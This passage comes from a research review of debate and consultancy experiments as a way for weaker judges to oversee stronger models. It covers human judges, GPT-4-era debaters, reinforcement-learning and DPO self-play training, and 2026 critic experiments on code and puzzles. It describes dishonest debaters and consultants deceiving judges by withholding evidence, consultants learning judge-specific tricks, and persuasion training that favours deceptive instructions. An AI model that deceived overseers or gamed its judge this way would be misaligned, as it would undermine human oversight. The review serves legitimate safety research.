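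The size of the advantage is uncertain. Michael and colleagues report *p* = 0.04, and a rough calculation from the sample sizes puts the true difference between about zero and 20 points. They also started debates in February 2023 but consultancies only in June, by which time some of the participants had changed. The difference remained barely significant (*p* = 0.0487) after an adjustment for who was judging. Judges varied widely in accuracy. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them.

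Calibration error is the average gap between how confident judges say they are and how often they are right. It was lowest in human debates, but judges in every condition were overconfident when they were most confident. Even in human debates, when judges were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. The scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which helps explain why human consultancies averaged −1.24, worse than stopping at once with 50% on each answer. Human debates averaged −0.89.

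One question that participants both debated and discussed in a consultancy shows what an opponent can add. In the story "The Cool War", a Russian spy, Pashkov, sells ammunition to two Cubans, and the judge had to decide why. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. In the debate, the debater defending the wrong answer quoted Pashkov saying that his side favours "any disturbance close to the United States." After the first round, the judge gave that answer a 70% probability. The opponent had already quoted a later passage in which the Cubans complain that a "fat little Russian" has framed them, and then added that Pashkov had planted their invoice in a stolen car. The first debater never contested this, and after three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer.

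In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer over eleven turns and kept returning to the remark about disturbances. The judge asked what evidence a dishonest debater would use for the other answer. The consultant quoted the report of the Cubans' arrest but stopped just before the line about framing. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding evidence, but still chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts because they were interesting, so they illustrate the mechanism but cannot show how common it is.

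### How the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates and consultancies in which the judge chose wrongly, about 25 of each, and often marked more than one cause for a mistake. In 52% of these consultancies, the judge failed to get a key piece of evidence from a dishonest consultant. Overall, dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time.

An opponent largely solves that problem, but only if the opponent notices the evidence. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to present an important piece of evidence when it was needed. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before anyone had replied to the opening statements.

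Michael and colleagues expected more skilled debaters and better-trained judges to make both kinds of mistake rarer, but expected the hiding of evidence in consultancy to get worse. That is plausible, but a more skilled honest debater would also face a more skilled liar. The researchers acknowledge this and say the effect of greater skill on both sides still needs testing.

### GPT-4 in place of the human debaters

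When GPT-4 argued, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much per round as people did, and in debates 35% of what it quoted was repetition. Judges also rated it lower than the human debaters at engaging with its opponent's arguments.

GPT-4 was especially bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it was a consultant defending the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one. Judges learned to ask it for a summary of the whole story, which could give away the answer it was supposed to argue against and leave little for an opposing debater to expose. Michael and colleagues suggest that training GPT-4 to be helpful and honest may have made it worse at deception.

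The researchers saw a trend from GPT-4 to skilled people, with accuracy rising from 78% to 84% in debate and falling from 80% to 74% in consultancy. The theory predicts this, but the comparison covers only two kinds of debater, which differ in much more than skill. Neither difference in accuracy was significant.

### Why did the result change?

| | Single-turn, 2022 | Two-turn, 2022 | Michael and colleagues, 2023 |
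|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | One, with no reply | An argument and a counter-argument | As many as the judge wanted |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to five minutes per verdict | Only what the debaters quoted |
| Quotations | Excerpts linked to their place in the story | Excerpts linked to their place in the story | Verified quotations, up to 250 characters a turn |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
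| Judge's questions | None | None | Between rounds |
| Baseline | Story alone, or story with excerpts | Story with excerpts | Assigned consultancy |

The different baselines might be enough to explain the different results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the excerpts. In 2023, Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposing advocates help more than one. The 2022 experiments did not include consultancy, where a lone advocate argues, and the 2023 experiment never showed judges the quotations without the arguments. If these comparisons had been made, debate might have beaten consultancy in 2022, and the arguments might have added nothing to the quotations in 2023. Assigned consultancy is also a weak baseline, as Roger argued.

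Michael and colleagues attribute the difference to three other changes. Their judges couldn't skim the story, so they had to depend on the debaters. The judges could also ask about whatever confused them. And because a debate could always go on for another round, a debater could never count on having the last word. Any of these changes could matter, but none of the three experiments tested them separately. The researchers found that in pilot debates without questions from the judge, judges were often confused and debates tended to end too early, but they give no accuracy figures.

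Researchers tested only one of these features on its own, a single round of rebuttal. In the two-turn experiment, the same judges gave verdicts before and after reading the counter-arguments, and their accuracy hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that one reply is enough, at least for judges who can consult the story, but it is weaker evidence about debates that continue until the judge is satisfied. In an experiment with models, the double consultancy of Arnesen and colleagues removed most of debate's advantage, which also suggests that hearing both sides may matter more than hearing them answer each other.

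The debaters' skill is harder to assess. The two-turn writers were professionals whose work the researchers rated highly, but no one tested them and the NYU debaters under the same protocol. Replacing people with GPT-4 kept the protocol the same, but GPT-4 was bad at lying. Verified quotation is probably not the explanation, since judges in all three experiments could see real text from the story.

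### What debates between people can say about models

The 2023 result is evidence that people can judge a dispute about a text they have not read when both sides know it well and argue competently. This matters for AI because a debate between excellent models would be of little use if people could not follow it. The result is not evidence that models argue well enough. GPT-4 did not in 2023, though Khan and colleagues found a clear advantage for debate between models the following year. The experiment also did not test debate as a way to train a model.

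The judges learned the correct answer after every session, and the group met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Someone overseeing a system on questions that nobody can answer would not get this feedback. The judges also started with almost no opinion about the story, whereas a person judging a political or medical claim often has one.

Hiding the story from the judge also tests only a narrow kind of expertise. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that withholding information is a poor substitute for a real difference in ability, because even a knowledgeable judge can fall for a lie too sophisticated for them to follow. Michael and colleagues were unsure whether their result would extend to gaps in reasoning skill.

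In debates between people, as in court cases, the better advocate may win whatever the facts. Debates between copies of one model would avoid this problem, but training could make the copies much better at deceiving judges than any student debater. Michael and colleagues could not rule out that a dishonest strategy their debaters never found would reliably beat their protocol. They thought that testing this might require AI systems that can debate well and that researchers can train hard to win.

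## Does debate between models help a judge who cannot read the text?

In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 argued. Within months, Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-4-Turbo, and human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after an assigned consultancy. Researchers at Anthropic and New York University also trained models to win such debates. All of these studies used stories from QuALITY that the judge could not read, so debate may have helped mainly by showing the judge passages from them. The debaters were also models from 2023 and early 2024, far weaker than current ones. The accuracy figures are therefore out of date, but the differences between conditions are still some evidence of how debate works.

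### Making debaters more persuasive

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and Mixtral 8x7B as debaters. Their software verified a quotation only if it matched a passage in the story word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

Best-of-N selection was the main method for making the debaters more persuasive without retraining them. The debater writes N versions of an argument (16 in the main experiments), another model scores them, and only the highest-scoring version enters the debate. The scoring model was GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story. It read each version next to a placeholder reply ("My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong"), and the score was the probability it gave to the debater's answer. GPT-4-Turbo was also the main model judge, so in the debates it judged, the same model had already selected the arguments.

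The researchers also tried critique and refinement. In this method, a critic that can read the story suggests improvements, another model picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises its argument. For the same number of model calls, best-of-N produced more persuasive debaters.

A tournament of 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection, measured persuasiveness. Opponents debated each question twice and swapped sides, because some answers are easier to defend. The win rates gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)). Claude 2.1 without selection had a rating of 0, and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had 141, so GPT-4-Turbo should win about 69% of debates between them. Computing these ratings doesn't require the correct answers, so a developer could also use them on questions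 that nobody can answer.

### Accuracy with human and model judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. In the final test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Unlike the judges in the 2023 experiment, they did not learn the correct answers as they went along.

| Judge | No help | Assigned consultancy | Debate | Able to read the story |
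|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 60% figure for people comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, and the 89% figure comes from the original QuALITY study. Khan and colleagues used only questions that all the careful readers in that study had answered correctly, so people who read the stories would probably have scored above 89% on these questions.

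People judged significantly more accurately with debate than with consultancy, whether or not they could ask questions (*p* = 0.048 with questions and 0.001 without). Questioning made no difference to human accuracy in debates, and it lowered the accuracy of model judges. Michael and colleagues had offered judges' ability to ask about whatever confused them as one explanation for their positive result, and this is evidence against it. Debate also beat consultancy for every model judge on a larger set of 400 questions.

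The human judges' confidence was a useful guide to which verdicts to trust. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Combining six judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to as much as 98%. The human judges were somewhat underconfident after debates, while the model judges were overconfident.

These results show that an opponent helps a judge who would otherwise hear only one side, chosen by coin toss, but not that debate is the best way to get an answer. A model that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so a person who accepted its answers would have beaten the average debate judge. Roger asked for this open-consultancy comparison, which favours debate only if the model might be trying to deceive the judge.

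### Why persuasion helped in debate but not in consultancy

In the tournament, debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on different questions. The judge was right more often when the debater had a higher rating. With consultants, the judge became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

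An invented example shows how this can happen. In assigned consultancy, accuracy is the average of how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often the judge rejects wrong ones. Suppose the judge believes a consultant 80% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. The judge then rejects 50% of wrong answers, and accuracy is (80 + 50)/2, or 65%. If best-of-N selection raises the rates of belief to 95% and 85%, the judge rejects only 15% of wrong answers, and accuracy falls to (95 + 15)/2, or 55%.

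Consultants defending wrong answers had more room to improve. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings had already made the models good at defending correct answers but poor at defending wrong ones, so selection mostly made them better at deceiving.

Both copies in a debate have the same skills, so a skill that works equally well for either answer gives neither side an advantage. The outcome depends on how much stronger the case for the truth is than the case for the lie. The more persuasive debaters used longer quotations, and more of their quotations were verified. This probably helped the honest side more because the story supports its answer.

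Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous among the strongest debaters, those at the level of GPT-4. It was also less pronounced when a different version of GPT-4 selected the arguments, so some of the gain depended on rehearsing with the same model that would judge the debate. In a smaller test with people as judges, debates by Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo led to less accurate verdicts than GPT-4-Turbo's had, as expected. But the results for Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were very similar despite a 139-point gap in their ratings, so people and model judges evidently find different things persuasive.

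Khan and colleagues also found that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which makes judges look more accurate than they are. The researchers reduced the problem by choosing tempting wrong answers and rewriting the prompts, but they did not know whether debate would work with models that were willing to deceive.

### Reinforcement learning at Anthropic

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes earlier work at Anthropic that used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 as debaters. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had failed to engage with each other over several rounds. The judge therefore compared two independent arguments, as in double consultancy, but training rewarded each debater for beating the other.

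Each debater's reward was the difference between the scores the judge gave the two answers, positive for the winner and negative for the loser. The judge was also trained, but on the correct answers. Radhakrishnan trained the debaters and the judge on 1,586 questions and tested them on another 500.

| Training step | Judge who reads the arguments | Judge who sees only the question and answers |
|---|---|---|
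| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The rise from 73.1% to 77.7% came from the judge becoming better at reading debates. Better guessing does not explain it, because the judge who saw only the question had the same training on the answer key and did not improve. Better debaters do not explain it either, because each percentage is an average over debaters from all stages of training, and only the judge changes from row to row.

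The debaters did become more persuasive through both training and best-of-N selection, but Radhakrishnan found no strong relation between their Elo ratings and the judge's accuracy, and attributes this to the limits of the models available at the time. The update did not include a consultancy condition. Its results also suggest that copies make good opponents because they are evenly matched. When one debater was much stronger than the other, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which of them had the correct answer. Training the judge reduced this effect but did not remove it.

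### Self-play with a fixed judge

Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed and trained only the debaters. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from 851 debates and 760 consultancies in the two earlier studies by Michael's and Khan's teams. Without this fine-tuning, its stated confidence was unreliable and it sided too readily with consultants. After fine-tuning, the researchers measured its confidence by the probability it gave to each debater's name as the next word, which was more reliable than asking it for a number. Roughly a tenth of the human verdicts were wrong, so the judge's training data included some errors.

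The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the judge and modified to read a whole story. It was first trained to imitate debates by people and GPT-4-Turbo, then trained on debates against itself using a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO). Ordinary DPO adjusts a model to make the better of two responses to the same prompt more likely, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. Using it for debates required two changes, because the judge gives a verdict only at the end and ordinary DPO ignores how much better one response is than the other.

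Because an opening speech comes before the verdict, the researchers score it by branching the debate. The debater being trained writes two openings, A and B, and two second speeches to follow each, making four complete debates. An opening's score is the judge's average final confidence in the debater's answer across the two debates that contain it. For example, if the debates with A end at 80% and 70% confidence, A scores 75%. If those with B end at 60% and 50%, B scores 55%.

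The difference between the scores then determines how strongly training should favour A. The target probability of preferring A is

σ(7 × (0.75 − 0.55)) = σ(1.4) ≈ 0.80, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If B had scored 0.73, the target would have been 0.53, and the model would have learned almost nothing. Ordinary DPO would have treated A as the winner in both cases. In a trial, debaters trained with graded preferences beat one trained with ordinary DPO. The second speeches give two more pairs to compare, so each branching debate produces three. With both sides of 1,252 questions, that makes 7,512 pairs for each of two rounds of training. The debater's reward never depended on the correct answer.

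On 433 questions kept out of training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (*p* < 10⁻⁶). The judge believed consultants trained in the same way about half the time, up from 36% before training, but was no more accurate.

The next table compares debate with the three forms of consultancy, with results averaged over the model versions saved during training. It also splits the questions by whether the debater, before self-play, chose to defend the correct answer when allowed to pick.

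| Format | All questions | Model chose the correct answer | Model chose the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Double consultancy closes seven points of the nine-point gap between assigned consultancy and debate. Debate also did better here than accepting the model's own choice, which was correct 66% of the time. That is a low baseline, however, because the researchers had trained the model to defend answers, not to find them.

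None of the three forms of consultancy became significantly more accurate as the consultant became more skilled. This might suggest that debate's advantage will grow as models improve, but only over consultants trained as these were, to persuade a judge who hears them alone. The results provide little evidence about consultants trained to beat a rival case, even though double consultancy tested consultants side by side.

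By the end of training, the debater was quoting 96% more words from the story. The consultant was quoting 70% fewer, although that change was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge. The debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants seem to have learned some tricks specific to the original judge, an example of judge hacking.

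These results concern judge accuracy. The researchers assigned the answers in every debate, so they did not test whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

A more recent experiment, using stories the judge could not read, gives limited support to the link between persuasion and accuracy. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) left the weights of their Qwen 2.5 models unchanged and improved the models' instructions for arguing. They began with 35 short instructions in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. After each tournament, they discarded half the instructions and had a model write variations on the rest. With the smallest model, instructions with higher Elo ratings led to more accurate verdicts (*r* = 0.892).

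That correlation comes from only ten questions and probably looks stronger because it includes a family of instructions that the researchers deliberately kept bad. In another run, with 100 questions, the deceptive instructions overtook the rational ones in the last two generations. The experiment had no consultancy condition. Reedi and colleagues also warn that rewarding persuasion alone can encourage deception.

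### Does debate only deliver the hidden passages?

Elasky and colleagues point out that some of the gains in these experiments may come from retrieving evidence rather than from checking answers better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites the similar criticism that verified quotations and private access to the text limit how well such experiments can test the theory of debate.

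Khan and colleagues varied what GPT-4-Turbo debaters could write. The model judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one, but the researchers kept them in the main experiments because people find them more natural to read. The judge's results match the 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues, in which written arguments gave judges no help beyond the excerpts. They also show that debate relies heavily on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without such quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct.

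Replies did not help model judges either. In debates of up to six rounds, Khan and colleagues got the best accuracy after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became a worse judge as the debate went on. Arnesen and colleagues found that debates with one round, in which neither side can answer the other, gave the same accuracy as debates with two. They concluded that either the debaters were refuting each other badly or the judge was ignoring the refutations. The theory of debate depends on one debater exposing the flaw in the other's lie, and there is little sign of that in these results.

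The evidence is more mixed when the judges are people. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. When people misjudged a debate, the most common cause was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations (67% of cases). But in 26% of cases the honest debater had not replied adequately to its opponent, and none of the surveyed judges said they usually decided after the first round. Rebuttal may therefore matter more to people than to models, though none of these studies tested this by giving people debates with and without replies.

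Judges did worse with a consultant than with two debaters, even though the consultant had as many words as both debaters together and could quote just as freely. So retrieval also cannot mean just showing the judge more text. In 74% of the consultancies that people misjudged, the judge had failed to get important evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. An opposing debater has a reason to produce that evidence, which is still retrieval, but of evidence that a dishonest expert arguing alone would not provide.

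Competition during training also improved the evidence that models gave the judge. In a separate experiment with single-round speeches, Arnesen and colleagues compared models trained for debate with models trained for consultancy. In both cases the judge saw two independent speeches side by side, and at first was equally accurate with both. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every version trained for debate than with any version trained for consultancy, although the difference from the final consultancy version was not statistically significant. Neither side could reply, so the debaters must have learned to make more useful opening cases, perhaps just by choosing better quotations.

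Debate's lead over double consultancy was 0.3 points on questions where the model preferred the correct answer and 3.7 points where it preferred the wrong one. This might be because replies matter most when the model is inclined to be wrong, but the debaters and consultants were also trained differently, which could explain the gap equally well.

Model judges seem to get most of the measured benefit of debate from seeing evidence selected by both sides. If that is all debate offers, it should stop helping when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Khan and colleagues tested this before they settled on hidden stories. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten standard tests, it did worse than when it answered alone using simpler methods. The one exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. When Claude 2, a weaker model, judged GPT-4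 debates on a broad test of academic knowledge, it did no better than it did without help.

These were early trials with prompted models, and Khan and colleagues did not take them as proof that debate needs hidden information. They suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit. On a set of very hard science questions, the debaters knew too little to make a persuasive case. Khan and colleagues recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

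## Does debate help when the judge can see the whole problem, as in mathematics and code?

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on questions in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge that the judge could see in full. Judges did better with debate than with assigned consultancy, but hardly better than when they answered alone. Experiments from 2026 found larger gains on code and puzzles for some pairs of models, and less convincing gains in mathematics.

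### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave each question one correct and one wrong answer. In three of the datasets, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. This was a story in QuALITY, a Wikipedia article in a set of yes-or-no questions, and an expert's explanation in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Five others had no such text and covered academic knowledge, common misconceptions, formal logic, mathematics, and the GPQA questions without the explanation. The ninth had questions about images, which the judge could also see.

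The mathematics task also required the judge to read code. It used grade-school word problems, such as how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The judge had to choose between two short Python programs, only one of which computed the right answer (5 hours for Joy). Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 32 programs for each problem, and the researchers ran them to find one that gave the right answer and one that did not.

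Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. In each of three rounds, it wrote four drafts and picked the most persuasive. The judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Across the tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy. The table compares debate with direct answering, where the judge had no help and no article.

| Judge | Tasks with a hidden article | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
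|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Direct answering better |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Direct answering better |

On the first group of tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article. On the image task, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.11).

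Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the results for two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped these two judges slightly or not at all. Even the small benefit is uncertain, since a *p*-value of 0.037 is not strong evidence when it is the only favourable result among four judges.

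These comparisons pool all five text tasks. The paper shows mathematics separately only in a bar chart, without a significance test, so GPT-3.5's gain may have come from other subjects. For mathematics, the study supports the claim that debate beats assigned consultancy, but not that it beats a judge working alone.

The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged, half about formal logic and half about common misconceptions. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not act on it. In half of the misconception debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had interpreted it to suit its answer. The sample is small, but in the logic debates the judge failed at the step debate most depends on, which is recognising a flaw once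 a debater has shown it.

Judges were no more accurate after three rounds of debate than after one, and picking the best of four drafts did not noticeably help. Asking judges to reason step by step made no difference or made them worse, perhaps because weak judges then trusted their own reasoning over the debaters'. More persuasive debaters improved verdicts much less on these tasks than on those where the judge could not see the text. Kenton and colleagues suspected that developers train models mostly to answer questions and seldom to judge debates, and that some training in judging might therefore help.

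### When the model chooses its side

Assigned consultancy is a weak baseline, so Kenton and colleagues also used their existing transcripts to study open consultancy and open debate. For open consultancy, they kept the transcripts in which the consultant was defending the answer it would have given if asked directly. For open debate, they treated the debater with that answer as having chosen its side, while its opponent still had to defend the other answer.

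An open consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge was much better at rejecting a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one. On the text tasks where the judge could see everything, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, while the weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy. Accuracy was also higher with open consultancy when the article was hidden from the judge.

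This can happen because the model usually chooses correctly, as it did on 84% of text questions with nothing hidden from the judge. Suppose that in 100 such questions, an opponent leads the judge to reject four more of the 84 right answers and four more of the 16 wrong ones. Accuracy stays the same, but the judge catches an additional quarter of the model's errors. That could be a good trade-off for someone using the verdicts as training rewards, because each wrong answer the judge accepts teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

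An opponent who must always disagree still makes bad arguments when the chosen answer is right. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose their answers freely, even if they pick the same one.

### Poor results on code

Elasky and Nakasako tested this in experiments reported in February 2026. GPT-5-nano judged debates by the stronger GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B. The tasks were Python programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In some debates both debaters proposed solutions, and in others one proposed a solution and the other criticised it. The judge could decide that both solutions were right or both were wrong.

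Judges were less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equally accurate in four, and more accurate in one. In that one condition, a GPT-5-mini debater working on the puzzles could pick the best of four drafts of each speech, and judges were right 80.1% of the time after debate and 75.0% after consultancy. In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the proposed solutions were at least as accurate as judges who read a debate.

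The worst result came when two copies of GPT-5-mini each proposed a program. The judge endorsed wrong programs 90% of the time after a debate, compared with 39% after two separate consultancies and 30% with no arguments. When both programs were wrong, the judge gave the correct verdict in 11% of debates and 62% of consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako think that when a judge watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections, it concludes that at least one must be right.

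In a May 2026 paper, Elasky and colleagues gave a different explanation, that many of the programming tests were faulty. They audited the 1,140 tasks in the original benchmark and flagged problems in 646. One task asked for a value for each day between two dates, inclusive. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten values, but the test required nine. A correct program would fail this test, so a judge who accepted the program would seem to have made a mistake.

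Faulty tests probably account for some of the 90%, but not for the results as a whole. The February experiments already used a partly corrected version of the benchmark. Debate also won only one of the eight conditions on the puzzles, where each solution can be checked exactly against an answer grid.

### A critic that is free to agree

For the May paper, Elasky and colleagues used stronger models and tasks that could be marked more reliably: 976 competitive-programming problems from the CodeContests+ dataset and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's solution, and after two rounds of speeches the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy.

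Most of the proposed solutions were correct, so the researchers measured success by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for two classes, correct and incorrect solutions. The F1 score for a class is twice the number of solutions the judge correctly put in it, divided by the sum of the number the judge put there and the number that belong there.

Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts them all is 60% accurate. Its F1 score is 2 × 60/(100 + 60) = 0.75 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375. After reading a critique, the judge rejects 20 of the 40 wrong answers and 5 of the 60 right ones. It has now accepted 75 answers, 55 of them correctly, and rejected 25, 20 correctly. The F1 scores become 2 × 55/(75 + 60) ≈ 0.81 and 2 × 20/(25 + 40) ≈ 0.62. Macro-F1 therefore rises from 0.375 to about 0.72, and accuracy rises from 60% to 75%.

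*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (rewritten in June 2026), gives these macro-F1 scores for the paper's five model pairings.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | +0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | +0.16 |
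| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.00 |

Debate produced statistically significant gains in the first three pairings. For the larger Qwen models, the gain fell from 14 points to about 7 when the researchers removed instructions telling the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own checks. They consider the smaller figure more reliable. The other two results do not rule out a small benefit, because the experiment could not reliably detect gains below about 3 to 5 points.

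A commenter on the post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 might favour debate merely because a critic makes the judge say "wrong" more often. The concern is reasonable. In the example above, a judge who accepted 60 of the 100 answers at random would accept 36 right ones and 24 wrong ones, and would score 0.5. That is well above the 0.375 scored by the judge who accepts everything, although the random judge knows no more.

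Elasky and colleagues replied with Youden's J, the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1. It is zero for random guessing or accepting everything, and about 0.42 for the judge who read the critique. By this measure, debate still had a significant advantage in all three pairings. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen models and by about 11 points for Gemini and Claude. So the gains on code and puzzles are real, though they look larger in macro-F1 than in accuracy.

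Most of the improvement over consultancy came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. The paper reports that the false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points in the three pairings, but this rate appears to be a share of all verdicts. The accuracy figures in the post's comments imply that the share of wrong solutions that judges endorsed fell by about 24 to 28 points. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often as under consultancy. One-sided explanations had helped them recognise good solutions but also led them to accept bad ones. The critic gave them specific reasons for doubt, such as an input on which the program would fail.

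Claude Opus 4.5 had a different bias when it saw a solution without any arguments. It tended to reject correct solutions to puzzles it could not solve itself. Adding the critic's opinion raised its acceptance rate by 33.3 percentage points for correct solutions and 8.5 points for wrong ones.

The speeches after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference. In the three pairings that benefited, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first opinion gave the same verdict as judges of full debates 94–99% of the time. Replacing the critic with a second consultant, who solved the problem independently, did not reproduce the gain on code. The second consultant had no significant effect with the larger Qwen models and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points with the smaller ones. For a single verdict, one critique is therefore as good as a debate and takes less computation. Elasky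 and colleagues leave open whether the later speeches would be useful in training.

### When does a critic help?

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

To test the first part, they compared the critic's opinions with the verdicts of a judge who saw only the solution. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, the critic was clearly better than this judge, and judges who had read the critic's opinion came within 3 points of its macro-F1. In the other two, the critic was slightly worse than the judge (gpt-oss) or less than a point better (the smaller Qwen models). The debating model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

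For the second part, they scored samples of the judges' responses on whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, judges had done so in 78–100% of correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges tended to report that the critic disagreed without checking whether it was right.

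Five pairings are too few to establish this rule, as Elasky and colleagues say. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so we cannot tell from these results whether one matters more than the other. The successful pairings also included the most capable models, and the puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, so general ability or the type of task might explain the pattern. The judge and debaters also always came from the same family of models, so they may be unusually good at interpreting each other's arguments, or prone to missing the same errors.

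The June post also weakens the case for the second condition. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of answers it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of this drop is expected, because questions the critic gets wrong are harder than average. But Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably often just accepting the critic's conclusion, despite instructions to verify the solution itself. Working through the problem evidently doesn't guarantee that the judge will catch the critic's mistakes.

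If judges mostly adopt the critic's opinion, a developer could skip the judge and use that opinion directly. That would be acceptable with a critic that is trying to be accurate, as this one was. But debate is supposed to remain useful even when neither model can be trusted, because each has a reason to expose the other. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 seems right to call the method a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The experiment supports asking a stronger model for a second opinion, but it provides little evidence on whether opposition keeps untrustworthy models honest.

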